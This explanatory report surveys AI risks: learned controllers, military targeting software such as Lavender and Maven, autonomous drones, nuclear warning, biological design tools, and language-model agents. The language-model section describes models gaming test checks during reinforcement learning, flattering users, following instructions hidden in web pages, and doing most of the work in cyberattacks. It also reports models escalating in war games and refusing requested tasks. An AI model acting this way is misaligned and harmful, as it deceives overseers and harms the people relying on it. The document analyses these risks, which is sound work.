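Engineers usually reply that they have controlled dangerous machines for a century. They certify designs, test parts, install circuit breakers and limit what a controller may do. In Google's cooling system, for example, a learned model proposes new settings every few minutes, the ordinary control system checks them against fixed limits, and staff can switch the model off. It hardly matters that nobody fully understands the model, because a simple program can detect a dangerous temperature.

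The method works less well when the danger is hard to measure. A limiter that stopped a car from hitting children would first have to recognise a child, which is the difficult part of driving. The maker then has to show safety by testing, which takes a very long time. In 2016 researchers at the RAND Corporation calculated that a driverless fleet would need to drive 275 million miles without a death to show with 95% confidence that it was no deadlier than human drivers. After each major software update, the miles already driven may also be weaker evidence of safety.

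Limits also need a safe state to fall back on. A trading program can stop, and the five-second pause in 2010 worked, but a plane has to keep flying. The San Francisco case showed that stopping a whole fleet may not be safe either. Neumann and Singh (2026) argue in *AI Safety Evaluations Need To Consider Cascading Effects* that auditors who check parts separately miss how effects build up between them. Their main example is chatbots, but the relays in 2003 had the same weakness.

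Established safety methods also fail when companies don't apply them. US rules already required firms like Knight to have limits that would block runaway orders. Boeing made MCAS about four times as powerful late in its development, and many of the regulator's staff did not know. Both mistakes happened without a learned controller, though using one might make a similar mistake harder to spot.

### The worst plausible accident

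E&E News' *NHTSA expands probe of Tesla’s ‘full self-driving’ mode* reports that the investigation covers over 3 million Teslas. If a faulty update reached all of them and took effect while 2% were driving with the system on, at least 60,000 cars would be affected. If one in 50 of those cars had a fatal crash, at least 1,200 people would die. This is unlikely because companies normally release updates in stages. A long blackout in extreme cold or heat could kill more people, perhaps tens of thousands, because almost everyone depends on a power grid.

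If a learned controller had a 1% chance each year of causing a blackout that killed 10,000 people, and each victim lost 40 healthy years, the expected loss would be 4,000 healthy years a year. The 1% is a guess, and probably too high while grid operators use AI mostly for forecasts. By the same measure, the 737 MAX crashes caused the loss of about 14,000 healthy years. Both figures are well below the 100,000 a year for System A, the hypothetical feed.

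Driverless cars could even make the total for this class negative. Nearly 40,000 people die on American roads each year. If the victims would otherwise have lived another 40 healthy years on average, preventing a tenth of those deaths would save about 160,000 healthy years a year.

An accident that killed millions is much harder to imagine. Utilities run different equipment, crews can operate much of it by hand, and a fault in one country's grid need not reach another continent. Attackers, perhaps with help from language models, could hit many systems on purpose, but a malfunctioning controller can't. The danger would grow if utilities everywhere ran the same learned controller and got updates from a single supplier, much as the cars in each robotaxi company's fleet already do.

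## How risky are autonomous weapons and AI targeting?

Unlike control systems, which do harm when something goes wrong, weapons do harm when they work. People worry that military AI will hit the wrong people, or make killing so cheap and fast that wars start more easily and grow larger. Military AI includes software that suggests targets to people, weapons that find and attack targets on their own, and AI used in nuclear warning and command. These differ in where a person makes the decision, though people often discuss them as one thing.

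### Where a person decides

Target-suggestion software takes data from drones, satellites and phone intercepts. Its models search for objects such as vehicles, or for people whose behaviour resembles that of known fighters, and produce a list of suggested targets. An officer checks each entry, a commander approves the strike and a crew carries it out, so someone can stop the attack at several points.

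The last human decision with an autonomous weapon is to choose an area and a type of target and switch the weapon on, so the operator may not know exactly what it will attack. Navies have used such weapons against incoming missiles for decades because people react too slowly. These weapons can also hit the wrong target. In 2003, American Patriot missile batteries, which relied heavily on automatic classification, shot down a British and an American aircraft over Iraq, killing three airmen.

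In nuclear forces, satellites and radars look for launches, staff at a warning centre judge whether an alarm is real, and a national leader decides whether to fire back. AI could help interpret the sensor data or advise the leader. As far as outsiders know, no state lets AI decide whether to launch.

### Target lists in Gaza

In April 2024 the Israeli magazine +972 and its Hebrew partner Local Call described Lavender, a program that scored people in Gaza on how likely they were to be militants. Six anonymous Israeli intelligence officers told them that Lavender had marked as many as 37,000 Palestinians, and that the army knew from a sample that about 10% of its selections were wrong. Some officers spent around 20 seconds on each name, mainly to confirm that the person was a man. The army also allegedly allowed strikes on a single junior militant even when it expected them to kill 15 or 20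 civilians.

At 20 seconds per name, one officer could review all 37,000 names in about five working weeks. If the 10 percent error rate held for the whole list, about 3,700 of the people on it did not belong there.

The Israeli military denied using AI to identify militants. It called Lavender "simply a database" for cross-referencing intelligence, and said analysts had to check independently that each target was lawful. But in a public talk in 2023, an Israeli intelligence officer had described a tool that learned from known Hamas members to find others, which fits the anonymous account better than it fits the denial. The military has confirmed a different program, the Gospel, which recommends buildings to attack. Nobody outside the military can tell how many deaths either program added. The army set the limits on civilian deaths, and they were so loose that many people would have died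 whichever target list it used.

### The Iran war

The United States used target-suggestion software on a large scale in the war that it and Israel began against Iran on 28 February 2026. The Maven Smart System, made by the data company Palantir, combines drone, radar and satellite feeds on one screen and recommends targets. With its help, the attackers struck more than 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours and 13,000 in the first month, according to *How Trump's Iran war was betrayed by AI* (O'Connor, 2026).

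Strikes on the first day hit a primary school in the town of Minab. A UN fact-finding mission counted 157 dead, including 123 children, and O'Connor gives slightly lower figures. EconoTimes' *Petraeus Says He Believes Human Made Final Call in AI-Assisted Minab Strike* (2026) relays a Bloomberg investigation based on sources who had taken part in the Pentagon's internal review. They said military records still labelled the school as a Revolutionary Guard facility, that Maven recommended it as a target, and that some staff trusted its recommendations too much. Specialists in preventing civilian harm never assessed the site, an omission Bloomberg linked to staff cuts. As of late November, the Pentagon had not published the review's findings.

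David Petraeus, the retired general in the headline, believes that a person made the final decision. If so, that person did not catch an outdated record. Such mistakes also happen without AI. In 1999 NATO bombed the Chinese embassy in Belgrade because American intelligence officers had mistaken it for a Yugoslav arms agency. Maven made targeting faster, cutting work on target lists from hours to minutes.

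People can still check targets carefully when AI lists them faster. If each of 1,000 targets took an analyst two hours to check, 250 analysts could check them all in one eight-hour shift, and the US military could surely find 250 analysts. Commanders chose how many targets to strike and how many people would check them. Since Minab, US Central Command has tightened its procedures and expanded its use of AI to verify intelligence, according to The Yeshiva World's *TARGETING OVERHAUL*.

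### Drones that finish an attack alone

In Ukraine, both armies jam the radio links that pilots use to steer drones. Many attack drones therefore carry software that can take over for the last stretch of the flight. The pilot picks a target on the video feed, and the drone keeps following it if the link fails. Kateryna Bondar of the Center for Strategic and International Studies, an American think tank, estimated in 2025 that this software raised the success rate from 10–20% to 70–80%. An army would need one or two drones to hit a target instead of about seven.

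A person still chooses the target of these drones, so they are not, strictly speaking, autonomous weapons. But the step to autonomy is fairly small, because software that can follow a vehicle can often recognise one. In 2025 Ukrainian military intelligence said that a Russian drone called the V2U could search for and select targets without a pilot. UN experts had earlier reported that a Turkish-made drone capable of attacking without a data link was used in Libya in 2020, but they did not establish that it had killed anyone while acting alone.

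Armies can keep drones under human control despite jamming. Both sides also fly drones that trail a thin optical fibre, which no radio jammer can block, so the pilot stays in control until impact.

| Claim | How well established |
|---|---|
| Israel used the Gospel to recommend buildings to attack | The Israeli military confirmed it |
| Lavender marked up to 37,000 people, some checked for 20 seconds | Six anonymous officers alleged it; the military disputes their account |
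| US forces used AI tools in the Iran war | The US commander confirmed it |
| Maven recommended the Minab school as a target | Bloomberg's anonymous sources said so; the Pentagon has published nothing |
| Drones in Ukraine complete attacks without a radio link after a pilot picks the target | Well documented |
| Russia's V2U selects its own targets | Ukrainian intelligence says so; there is little independent evidence |

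### Nuclear warning and command

In September 1983 a Soviet satellite system reported five American missiles on their way. Stanislav Petrov, the officer on duty, judged it a false alarm, partly because a real attack would have involved far more missiles. He was right, as the satellites had mistaken sunlight on clouds for launches.

Better software might have avoided that error, but even an excellent detector would give mostly false alarms because real attacks are so rare. Face recognition can have the same problem in a crowd. Suppose a system would detect any real attack and gives one false alarm every ten years. If the chance of a real attack is 1 in 1,000 a year, about 99% of its alarms are false. An officer who trusts the system because it is usually right about everything else could easily forget this.

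AI might also make nuclear war more likely without being involved in the decision to launch. In 2018, Edward Geist and Andrew Lohn of the RAND Corporation warned that a country might fear an enemy's AI could find its hidden missiles and submarines. That fear would give the country a reason to fire early in a crisis, even if the AI couldn't find them.

The United States, Britain and France committed in 2022 to keeping people in control of nuclear launches, and the American and Chinese presidents agreed on the same principle in 2024. Russia has made no such promise. It inherited Perimeter, a Soviet system meant to let a few officers in a bunker retaliate if an attack had killed the leadership. Perimeter reportedly still needed those officers to act.

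Nuclear war could kill so many people that even a tiny change in its probability matters. If AI raised the yearly chance of a nuclear war by 1 in 10,000, and the war killed 100 million people who would each have lived another 40 healthy years, the expected loss each year would be 400,000 healthy years. That is four times the figure for System A, the hypothetical feed. The victims of the Minab strike lost roughly 8,000 healthy years in total, assuming 50 each. However, the 1 in 10,000 is invented, and AI could instead lower the chance of war if better sensors prevent false alarms.

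### The case for ranking weapons first

Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at Berkeley, argues that autonomous weapons could become weapons of mass destruction. Rifles and piloted drones need roughly one person for each weapon in use, but if weapons need no supervision, a few people can launch as many as they can afford. Such weapons would also leave buildings standing and could pick out victims by age, sex or apparent ethnicity. Russell helped make *Slaughterbots*, a 2017 film in which swarms of tiny drones kill students and politicians.

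Paul Scharre, a former US Army Ranger who studies military technology, replied that governments would develop defences and that terrorists could not easily obtain such weapons in huge numbers. Russell and three colleagues answered that the defences tested so far had performed poorly. The war in Ukraine has since provided evidence for both sides. Ukraine's president said in 2024 that the country could make 4 million drones a year, far more than most people expected in 2017. But if Ukraine used that many in a year when about 400,000 Russian soldiers were killed or wounded, it would use about ten drones per casualty, even if drones caused every casualty.

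Soldiers protect themselves from drones by dispersing, digging in, hanging nets and jamming signals. Civilians going about their day in a city don't, so an attacker might need far fewer drones per victim there. Russell's scenario also requires an attacker who wants to kill huge numbers of civilians and has industrial backing. Some governments have met both conditions in the past. They could kill on that scale with older weapons, but they needed many people to take part, and some of those people refused or told others what was happening.

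Autonomous weapons might also make wars easier to start. A leader who can attack without risking soldiers has less to explain to voters, though the consequences may come later. Steven Feldstein of the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace told O'Connor that leaders had confused the speed and scale of strikes with victory. By July 2026 the American commander had reportedly warned that he had almost run out of targets on his list in Iran, but the fighting continued into November.

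Fast autonomous weapons could also escalate a conflict before leaders understand what is happening. If two countries' drones met at a border, one might wrongly classify a manoeuvre as an attack and fire, and the others might respond within seconds. The share crash of May 2010 spread in a similar way, but no one has the authority to halt two rival armies as an exchange could halt trading.

### Precision, defences and human command

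Defenders of military AI argue that it can spare civilians. A machine does not panic, seek revenge or fire early to protect itself. The roboticist Ronald Arkin has argued that robots could eventually obey the laws of war better than soldiers do. A small guided drone that hits one vehicle kills fewer bystanders than an artillery barrage aimed at the same road.

There is little sign yet that targeting software has reduced civilian harm. In *Maven's dawn*, an investigation for the monitoring group Airwars, Shabibi (2026) studied Somalia, where US forces began using early Maven software in December 2017. Civilian harm rose after that, and Shabibi found no evidence that the software had reduced it. This doesn't prove that Maven caused the increase, because it is still classified which strikes the software assisted, and the Trump administration had loosened its rules for attacks in Somalia earlier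 in 2017.

Larry Lewis, who has advised the US government on civilian harm, suggests why precision may not help much. In his experience, civilians often died because nobody challenged a false assumption. If a school is wrongly listed as a barracks, a more accurate missile won't protect it. AI that copies current practice can repeat such errors faster. Lewis told O'Connor that armed forces rarely ask for features that prevent civilian harm, so they don't get them.

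American policy requires "appropriate levels of human judgment" over the use of force, but doesn't ban autonomous weapons or specify how long a check should take. At a hearing in Washington in September, critics warned that targeting may move faster than people can verify it, as Oliverio (2026) reported in *AI military targeting may move faster than humans can authenticate, critics warn*. Human command is a safeguard if the person has time, independent information and permission to refuse. Petrov had a reason to doubt the computer, but someone checking a name from Lavender had 20 seconds, according to the anonymous officers.

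### Language models in war games

In 2024 Juan-Pablo Rivera and colleagues tested five language models, including GPT-4 and Claude 2, in simulated conflicts. In each simulation, copies of one model led eight invented countries for 14 turns, choosing from 27 actions that ranged from peace talks to nuclear attack. The researchers scored each action by severity. All five models tended to escalate, even in a scenario that began without a conflict, and sudden jumps in severity were hard to predict. Nuclear attacks were rare and came mostly from a version of GPT-4 that had not been trained to follow instructions and avoid harm.

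Kenneth Payne of King's College London ran a harsher test, published in February 2026. GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash led rival nuclear powers through 21 simulated crises. Each pair of models played six games, and each model played itself once. Every turn, a model assessed the situation, predicted its opponent's move, and chose a public signal and an action, which could differ. In 95% of the games, at least one side used tactical nuclear weapons, the smaller kind intended for battlefields. All-out nuclear attacks were much rarer. No model chose to make a concession. GPT-5.2 was restrained in open-ended games but escalated sharply when games had a deadline.

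The 95% figure comes from games that Payne built around a nuclear crisis, with nuclear weapons as an option, so it is not the chance that these models would start a nuclear war. The games had no real consequences for the models, which may have been imitating the novels and strategy books they were trained on, where crises tend to get worse. Payne had no human players to compare them with, but Max Lamparth and colleagues compared models with 214 national security experts in a fictional crisis between the United States and China. The models' choices overlapped considerably with the experts', but some models were more aggressive, and telling a model that its players were strict pacifists made little difference.

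In a real crisis, a tired officer might ask a language model to summarise the options and accept the order in which it lists them. That is easier to imagine than a government giving a model the launch codes, which none has proposed. The games are relevant to the officer's case because they show that a detail such as a deadline can completely change a model's advice.

### The Pentagon and Anthropic

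*AI Giants Work Hand-in-Hand With the Pentagon, Contracts Reveal* (Biddle, 2026) describes records of military work with OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and xAI. Anthropic's terms barred the use of its Claude models for lethal autonomous warfare or domestic surveillance. Anthropic refused to relax these terms, and in February 2026 the Trump administration declared it a supply chain risk. OpenAI made its own deal with the Pentagon within hours, and said the agreement kept people responsible for the use of force.

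Anthropic sued, and two courts reached different conclusions. In August a federal judge in California ruled that the government had illegally punished the company for criticising its views, according to ABC News' *Judge says Pentagon's measures against Anthropic were 'illegal and baseless'* (2026). In September an appeals court in Washington voted two to one to uphold the Pentagon's designation of Anthropic as a supply chain risk under a separate law. According to Stanciuc's *Appeals court upholds Pentagon supply chain risk label on Anthropic* (2026), the majority reasoned that restrictions built into Claude had more than once stopped it from doing tasks that government users requested, and that the president and his defence secretary should decide how to balance the risks.

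There are serious arguments for and against letting a company limit how the military uses its models. Elected governments answer for how they fight, and a supplier's software could fail in the middle of an operation because the company disapproves of it. But a developer may know better than its customer where a model is unreliable, and Congress has passed no law that would replace the limits in a contract. One company's refusal has little effect by itself, because the military can switch suppliers. By September, the military was close to moving all its classified AI work off Anthropic's models (Vincent, 2026, *DOD poised to move all classified AI workloads off Anthropic by October*).

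### The UN talks

The EU's AI Act exempts military systems, so the main effort to regulate them internationally is at the UN. States have discussed autonomous weapons in Geneva since 2014 under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, which has 128 parties and decides by consensus. The UN expert group adopted its latest report on 4 September 2026. By then, over 70 states had said they were ready to negotiate on the basis of the group's draft text, according to Stop Killer Robots (2026), a campaign coalition.

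A UN review conference ended on 21 November without a mandate to negotiate a treaty on autonomous weapons. The United States preferred voluntary norms, and Russia argued that existing law already covers these weapons, according to Jurist's *UN arms conference falls short of treaty mandate on autonomous weapons* (2026). The conference gave the expert group another two years, through 2028, to draft an instrument, and states will decide afterwards whether it should be binding. The Swiss chair called this a "significant step forward", while the International Committee of the Red Cross regretted the lack of a clear mandate. Three days later, its president, Mirjana Spoljaric, told the UN Security Council that no weapon should put the conduct of hostilities beyond human control.

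Supporters of a treaty could leave the Geneva talks and negotiate without the states that object, as campaigners did with landmines in the 1990s. Jurist reports that 98 states support a binding instrument or are open to negotiating one. The landmine treaty led many countries to destroy their stocks, but the United States, Russia and China never joined, and five European countries near Russia decided to leave in 2025. A treaty on autonomous weapons would also not cover much of what has already gone wrong. For instance, it would not have applied to the strike on Minab if a person approved that strike.

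## Are specialised biology models more dangerous than language models?

Some researchers worry more about biological design tools than about autonomous weapons, even though the tools have no known victims, because a virus makes copies of itself while an army needs another drone for each attack. The tools are also a good test case for whether a narrow system can carry extreme risk.

### What the tools do

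A protein is a chain of smaller molecules called amino acids. They come in 20 main kinds, so a scientist can write a protein as a string of letters. The chain folds into a shape that largely determines what the protein does. Some tools, such as Google DeepMind's AlphaFold, predict the shape from the string. Others generate strings for new proteins meant to have a chosen shape or stick to a chosen molecule.

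A third kind of tool scores sequences. A model trained on natural proteins or DNA can estimate how probable any given sequence is, and researchers use this to judge a mutation:

score = log P(mutated sequence) − log P(original sequence)

A very negative score means the mutated sequence looks unlike those that have survived evolution, often because the mutation impairs a biological function. Geneticists use such scores to help decide which of a patient's mutations might cause disease.

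Chatbots learn from textbooks, web pages and forum posts, while biological design tools learn mostly from databases of molecules. According to Epoch AI's *Expanding our analysis of biological AI models*, their most common source of training data is the Protein Data Bank, an archive of protein structures. *A comprehensive survey of genome language models in bioinformatics* reports that the genome model Evo learned from 2.7 million microbial genomes. Evo can continue a stretch of DNA much as a chatbot continues a sentence, but it can't explain to a beginner how to keep cells alive.

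### Floor and ceiling

Sandbrink (2023) bases his comparison on this difference in *Artificial intelligence and biological misuse*. Language models could give less skilled people abilities that only experts have today. His example is Aum Shinrikyo, a Japanese cult that tried and failed to make biological weapons in the 1990s. Its lead scientist had a PhD in virology but still made mistakes that a chatbot might have corrected.

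Design tools could raise the ceiling of harm, the worst outcome an expert can cause. Some biologists think natural diseases face a trade-off between spreading easily and killing their hosts, and Sandbrink feared that a design tool might one day get around it. He also thought the tools could make biological weapons more attractive to governments. The United States left the biological weapons it developed in the 1960s out of its war plans, partly because they might have harmed friendly troops, and a more predictable weapon would weaken that objection. He called most of these risks speculative.

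As an invented example of how the two effects combine, suppose 10,000 people could carry out a biological attack, each has a one in ten million chance of doing so in a given year, and an attack kills a million people.

| Situation | People able to attack | Deaths per attack | Expected deaths per year |
|---|---|---|---|
| No AI | 10,000 | 1 million | 1,000 |
| Language models help novices | 100,000 | 1 million | 10,000 |
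| 500 experts can use a design tool | 10,000 | 10 million for those 500, 1 million for the rest | 1,450 |
| Anyone able to attack can use the design tool | 100,000 | 10 million | 100,000 |

Design tools look much less dangerous than language models here because so few people can use them. But if they let each of those 500 experts kill a billion people instead of 10 million, they would add about 50,000 expected deaths a year, more than language models add. The last row is the worst of the four because the two effects multiply.

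### What design tools have achieved

An early warning came from chemistry in 2022, when Fabio Urbina and colleagues at a small American drug company described setting their drug-discovery model to seek toxic molecules rather than avoid them. In under six hours it listed 40,000 candidates, including a known nerve agent. The researchers made none of them, so the toxicity of the new ones was only predicted, and a chemist would still have had to find a way to produce them.

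The evidence from biology is stronger because researchers built what the models designed. A team led by Brian Hie of Stanford University and the Arc Institute used versions of Evo to write complete genomes for bacteriophages, viruses that infect bacteria and are harmless to people. The team announced the work in 2025 and published it in *Science* in August 2026. Xinhua's *AI used to design novel bacteriophage genomes in the lab* (2026) reports that the team generated thousands of candidates and built 285, of which 16 worked. Some of the 16 were better than a natural phage at killing bacteria, and a mixture of them killed strains that had become resistant to the natural phage.

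A success rate of about 6% is remarkable for whole genomes, but it doesn't carry over easily to human diseases. These phages have tiny genomes, and biologists have studied their relatives for decades. The team could also find the 16 working designs by testing all 285 on bacteria, but nobody has a comparable test for how a new virus would spread among people. *From prompts to genomes* points out that a sequence can look fluent and still not work, since a virus must also copy itself, package its genes and suit its host.

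### Screening DNA orders

Making a biological design almost always requires DNA, which most laboratories buy from specialist companies. Many of these companies compare each order with a list of dangerous sequences and investigate any match. Design tools threaten this check because they can propose a protein that has the shape of a dangerous one but a sequence unlike any on the list.

In a study published in 2025, Bruce Wittmann, Eric Horvitz and colleagues at Microsoft and elsewhere used AI tools to redesign known toxins and other dangerous proteins on a computer, and found that screening software missed many of the new versions. They told the software's makers before publishing, and the repaired programs caught about 97% of the versions judged most likely to work. *The limits of sequence-based biosecurity screening tools* (Horvitz, 2026) then examined whether four repaired programs could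 recognise redesigned proteins from short fragments. Two did so reliably, exceeding US guidelines, and upgrades improved the other two.

These tests show that defenders can repair a gap once they know about it, but they don't show how many of the missed proteins would have been dangerous. Other researchers, who made harmless stand-ins in the laboratory, found that it is still hard to use design tools to produce proteins that both escape screening and work. Screening remains voluntary for many sellers, which may be the larger weakness, because a buyer refused by one company can try another that doesn't check.

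### Do language models help novices?

Language models do very well on written biology tests. METR (2026), a group that measures what AI systems can do, notes that OpenAI's o3 model outperformed 94% of virologists on troubleshooting questions in their own specialities. Zhang, Knight and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks*, gave novices difficult computer-based problems, some taking up to 13 hours. Novices with language models were about four times as accurate as those with only the internet, and they beat experts on three of the four tests that experts also took. The models often did even better alone, so the novices were not using their full abilities.

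Results from laboratory work have been different. In *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026) gave 153 people with little laboratory experience eight weeks in a laboratory to attempt tasks resembling the steps for making a virus from its genetic sequence. Half the participants could use only the internet, and the other half could also use the best language models of mid-2025, without their usual safety filters. Of the 77 people with language models, 4 completed the three core tasks, compared with 5 of the 76 without. Both groups named YouTube as their most useful resource.

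So few people finished that the trial could easily have missed a real effect. People with language models got further through most of the steps. Pooling all the tasks, the researchers estimated that a language model made success on a typical task 1.4 times as likely, with a plausible range from 0.74 (a slight hindrance) to 2.62.

*Why didn't LLMs uplift novices in the lab?*, a November 2026 reanalysis by Rodriguez, Mak and Admans, gives another explanation for the result, which many readers took as proof that laboratory skill protects society. The reanalysis looked at a step in which participants chose pieces of DNA from a list, which requires no manual skill. The original analysis had counted 56 people in the language-model group as choosing correctly. According to their notebooks, only 29 used a combination and method that could have worked, and 12 succeeded. Counting only those 29 raises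 the success rate for the manual part from 21% to as much as 41%. Wrong advice from the models was part of the problem, and Rodriguez and colleagues found that 2026 models no longer make several of the same mistakes.

Experts gain from language models too, so the division into floor and ceiling is less clear. In a 2026 test by Anthropic, biologists with PhD-level training planned a hypothetical biological catastrophe. Those with a language model scored 0.64 on average, compared with 0.37 for those with only the internet, though no plan was fully workable.

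### Skill, materials and delivery

Sceptics reply that a design tool doesn't help with the steps that come after planning. An attacker still has to get materials, keep an organism alive, produce enough of it and spread it, all without getting caught. Aum Shinrikyo had money, laboratories and trained scientists, and its biological attacks still failed.

*The Myth of the “Tacit Knowledge” Barrier*, by Jia, Bostock and Mak of the biosecurity nonprofit SecureBio, argues that people rely too much on the first of these obstacles. It argues that the simplest kinds of misuse need only basic laboratory skills, which many people could learn. If this is right, better advice from language models matters more than the 2025 trial suggests. But the argument addresses only skill, so the problems of materials and delivery remain.

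The same tools also help defenders. *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* (2026) describes how researchers used protein models during the COVID-19 pandemic to predict which variants would escape immunity and to speed up work on vaccines and treatments. The designed phages may lead to treatments for infections that antibiotics no longer cure, according to Kovac in *AI just created a virus not found in nature*. Far more people want to cure diseases than to cause them. However, a newly designed vaccine still needs months of trials and manufacturing, as well as regulatory approval, which an attacker doesn't need.

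### How well protected are the tools?

Epoch AI found 1,196 biology models released since September 2024, including leading language models, and checked what their developers had reported about safety.

| | Share of models |
|---|---|
| Leading language models with any documented safeguard | 95% |
| Other biology models with any documented safeguard | 1.4% |
| All models with a documented risk assessment | 2.5% |
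| All models with published weights | 23% |
| All models with published code for running them | 58% |

The gap in the first two rows is partly reasonable, because most biology models do nothing alarming. RAND's *Risk Index Observatory (RIO) for AI Biological Tools* describes an earlier review of 57 leading tools, which rated 13 as a high concern and another 15 as worth a closer look. Universities make most biology models, often with small budgets and a tradition of sharing. The largest ones are trained with about a hundredth of the computing power used for a leading language model. GovAI's *Managing Risks from AI-Enabled Biological Tools* warns that rules triggered by computing power may therefore miss the dangerous ones.

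A documented safeguard may not work well, either. Almost 90% of participants in the study by Zhang and colleagues reported little difficulty getting sensitive information from language models. SecureBio's *Measuring Biosecurity Safeguard Effectiveness with BioTIER* found large differences in what models refuse to answer, and a few closed models had the strongest protection. The makers of the second version of Evo left certain dangerous viruses out of its training data, but anyone with a model's weights can try to train the missing ability back in.

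*A Framework for Managed Access to Biological AI Tools* (Carter and Butchello, 2026) proposes controlling who can use the tools. *Risk Thresholds and Policy Responses for AI-Enabled Biological Tools* (Lee, 2026) suggests agreeing in advance on what to do if a tool reaches a given level of capability, so that ordinary tools stay open. In a commentary on the phage study, Thomas Inglesby and Moritz Hanke of Johns Hopkins University called for laws requiring companies to screen DNA orders. Screening seems the best single measure, because it applies whether the buyer got help from a chatbot, a design tool or neither.

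### When agents run the tools

Design tools have mostly been hard to use, because they often lack a simple interface and users have to prepare data, write code and interpret the output. An agent built on a language model can do some of this for them. *Can LLM Agents Select and Engage with Biological Tools?* (Lee, Worland and colleagues, 2026) tested seven models on this. Many scored around 80% when asked which tool performs a given function, but all did worse when they had to work out the right tool from a realistic scenario. The agents could also run two real tools, though few did so reliably. Closed models often refused tasks that involved viruses. The study took place entirely on computers, so nobody checked whether the proteins the agents designed would work.

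*Frontier AI Agents and Biological Tools* (2026), from the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body for the leading AI companies, concludes that combining agents with biological tools could increase what both novices and experts can do. It also warns that agents may bypass a tool's built-in safeguards, or help someone rebuild a tool whose makers have restricted it. The last row of the table shows this step in the invented example. The harm would then be hard to assign to one class of AI system, because the language model would supply the skill needed to get the design from the design tool.

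### Which adds more risk?

Language models probably add more biological risk today than biological design tools do, because far more people can use them and they help both novices and experts with planning and troubleshooting. The evidence that they help comes mainly from computer-based tests, and the one large laboratory trial found little benefit from models that are now well out of date. Design tools add less risk for now because they mostly help people who already have rare skills and a good laboratory, and those people still have to make and test what the tool proposes.

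This could change as the tools need fewer attempts to produce a working design. A government weapons programme would benefit first, since it already has the scientists and doesn't need a chatbot to teach them. For everyone else, the danger from design tools depends largely on how well AI agents learn to run them. Researchers broadly agree on this direction but not on the size of the risk. *A roadmap for safeguarding against AI bioweapons* (Owens, 2026) reports that RAND researchers have called it potentially catastrophic yet manageable. A narrow model could contribute to an extreme catastrophe, but present evidence suggests it would need help from a skilled team or a capable language model.

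## What harm can language models and the agents built on them do?

A language model that gives advice on biology can also write code for breaking into computers, argue about taxes or keep a lonely teenager company. These abilities weren't built one by one by its developers, and how they arise explains much of what goes wrong.

### From predicting text to taking action

Developers begin by cutting a huge body of text into tokens, which are words or parts of words. The model takes in a passage and gives every possible next token a probability. Training then adjusts the model's numbers to reduce

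loss = −log p

where p is the probability it gave to the token that actually came next. Suppose the text runs "The capital of France is Paris". With natural logarithms, a model that gave "Paris" a probability of 10% has a loss of 2.3, and one that gave it 90% has a loss of 0.1. Nobody sets out to teach the model geography, but knowing some geography lowers the loss. So does being able to add, follow a computer program or keep track of what a character in a story believes. Developers can't predict exactly which abilities will appear, so they discover many of them by testing the finished model.

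This stage, called pretraining, produces a model that only continues text. If someone types in a question, it may add more questions, as if completing an exam paper. Developers therefore train it further on examples of good answers. They also have people compare pairs of answers, and adjust the model to produce more answers like the preferred ones. The model learns to follow instructions and to refuse some of them. It can also learn to flatter, because people often prefer answers that agree with them.

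To improve a language model's reasoning, developers give it problems whose answers a program can check, such as calculations or code that must pass a test. The model writes out its reasoning before answering, and training by reward, called reinforcement learning, strengthens whatever habits led to a correct result. Because the program checks only the result, a trick that passes the test gets the same reward as a real solution.

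The model in an agent still only writes text, but ordinary software runs the commands it writes and returns the results as text. For example, someone might ask an agent to fix a billing program that overcharges customers. The model requests the code, changes a line and runs the tests. Two tests fail, so it uses the error messages to try again. It may repeat these steps hundreds of times. Some companies run hundreds of agents that send each other messages.

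Instructions, web pages and emails all reach the model as text, so an attacker can hide an instruction in a web page and the model may follow it as if it came from the user. In *Machines of Ruthless Efficiency*, Carlini (2025) imagines a bank that uses a model to review business loans, and a gang that finds a string of characters that makes the model approve fraudulent loans. Carlini, who researches such attacks, thought the field had made far too little progress on defences in a decade.

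### Shared faults and cheap labour

People use the same few models for thousands of purposes, so one mistake can affect all those uses at once. In April 2025 OpenAI released an update that made ChatGPT flatter its users and endorse bad ideas, and withdrew it within days. ChatGPT had around 500 million weekly users at the time. A bad change to an app's feed also reaches everyone quickly, but it only affects what people see in that app, while the flattering model was answering medical questions and commenting on business plans.

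Carlini's main worry is cost. He argues that models don't have to be brilliant to do great harm, because they can do ordinary work for almost nothing. A scam tailored to one person pays only if

p × v > c

where p is the chance that the victim falls for it, v is the amount stolen and c is the cost of preparing it. Suppose p is 2%. If a swindler has to do $200 worth of research on each victim, the scam pays only against people who could lose more than $10,000. If a model does the research for 20 cents, it pays against anyone who could lose more than $10. Carlini noted in March 2025 that models had become 100 times cheaper in three years.

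Carlini applies the same reasoning to surveillance. A government can already record phone calls and turn them into searchable text, but it still needs people to make sense of what it finds, whereas a language model could read everything.

He also expects companies to use models for jobs they do badly, because the models are cheap and don't complain. He finds it plausible that this could cause a billion dollars of harm, spread across a few hundred million people. That is a few dollars per person, too little for anyone to sue over and much too little to be recorded in an incident database.

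### Break-ins

Criminals and spies were using agents for large parts of their cyberattacks by 2025. That August, Anthropic reported that one criminal had used its Claude models to steal data from at least 17 organisations and threaten to publish it. In November it described a campaign it attributed to a Chinese state-sponsored group, which used Claude to try to break into about 30 companies and government agencies and succeeded with a few. Anthropic estimated that the model did 80–90% of the work, with people stepping in for only a handful of decisions. Claude also reported finding passwords that turned out not to work, so the group had to check its results.

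Models have improved a lot since then. ExploitGym, a test published in May 2026, measures how many of 898 known flaws in real software a model can turn into a working attack. According to results quoted in *OpenAI's accidental cyberattack against Hugging Face is science fiction that happened* (Willison, 2026), Claude Mythos Preview succeeded with 157 flaws and GPT-5.5 with 120, while most of the other systems managed fewer than 15. Only a few models therefore had the most dangerous ability, at least for a while.

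Defenders can use the same ability to find flaws before attackers do. In a US government contest that ended in August 2025, automated systems found 54 flaws that the organisers had planted in widely used software and repaired 43 of them. They also found 18 flaws that nobody had planted. Defenders have some lasting advantages, since they can search their own code before releasing it, and a flaw stays fixed once everyone has installed the repair.

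Repairing flaws takes much longer than finding them, though. Someone has to write and test each repair, and then every organisation that uses the software has to install it, often on machines it can't easily switch off. Hurried repairs can also break things. In November 2026, outages hit Microsoft, JPMorgan Chase, Apple and the US National Security Agency within a week. The Associated Press (November 2026), in *Tech outages are piling up, and AI is raising the stakes*, reported that the government and the companies had no evidence of a cyberattack or of a link between the outages. But the US director of national intelligence blamed the agency's outage on patching, and organisations are now racing to patch flaws that AI has found.

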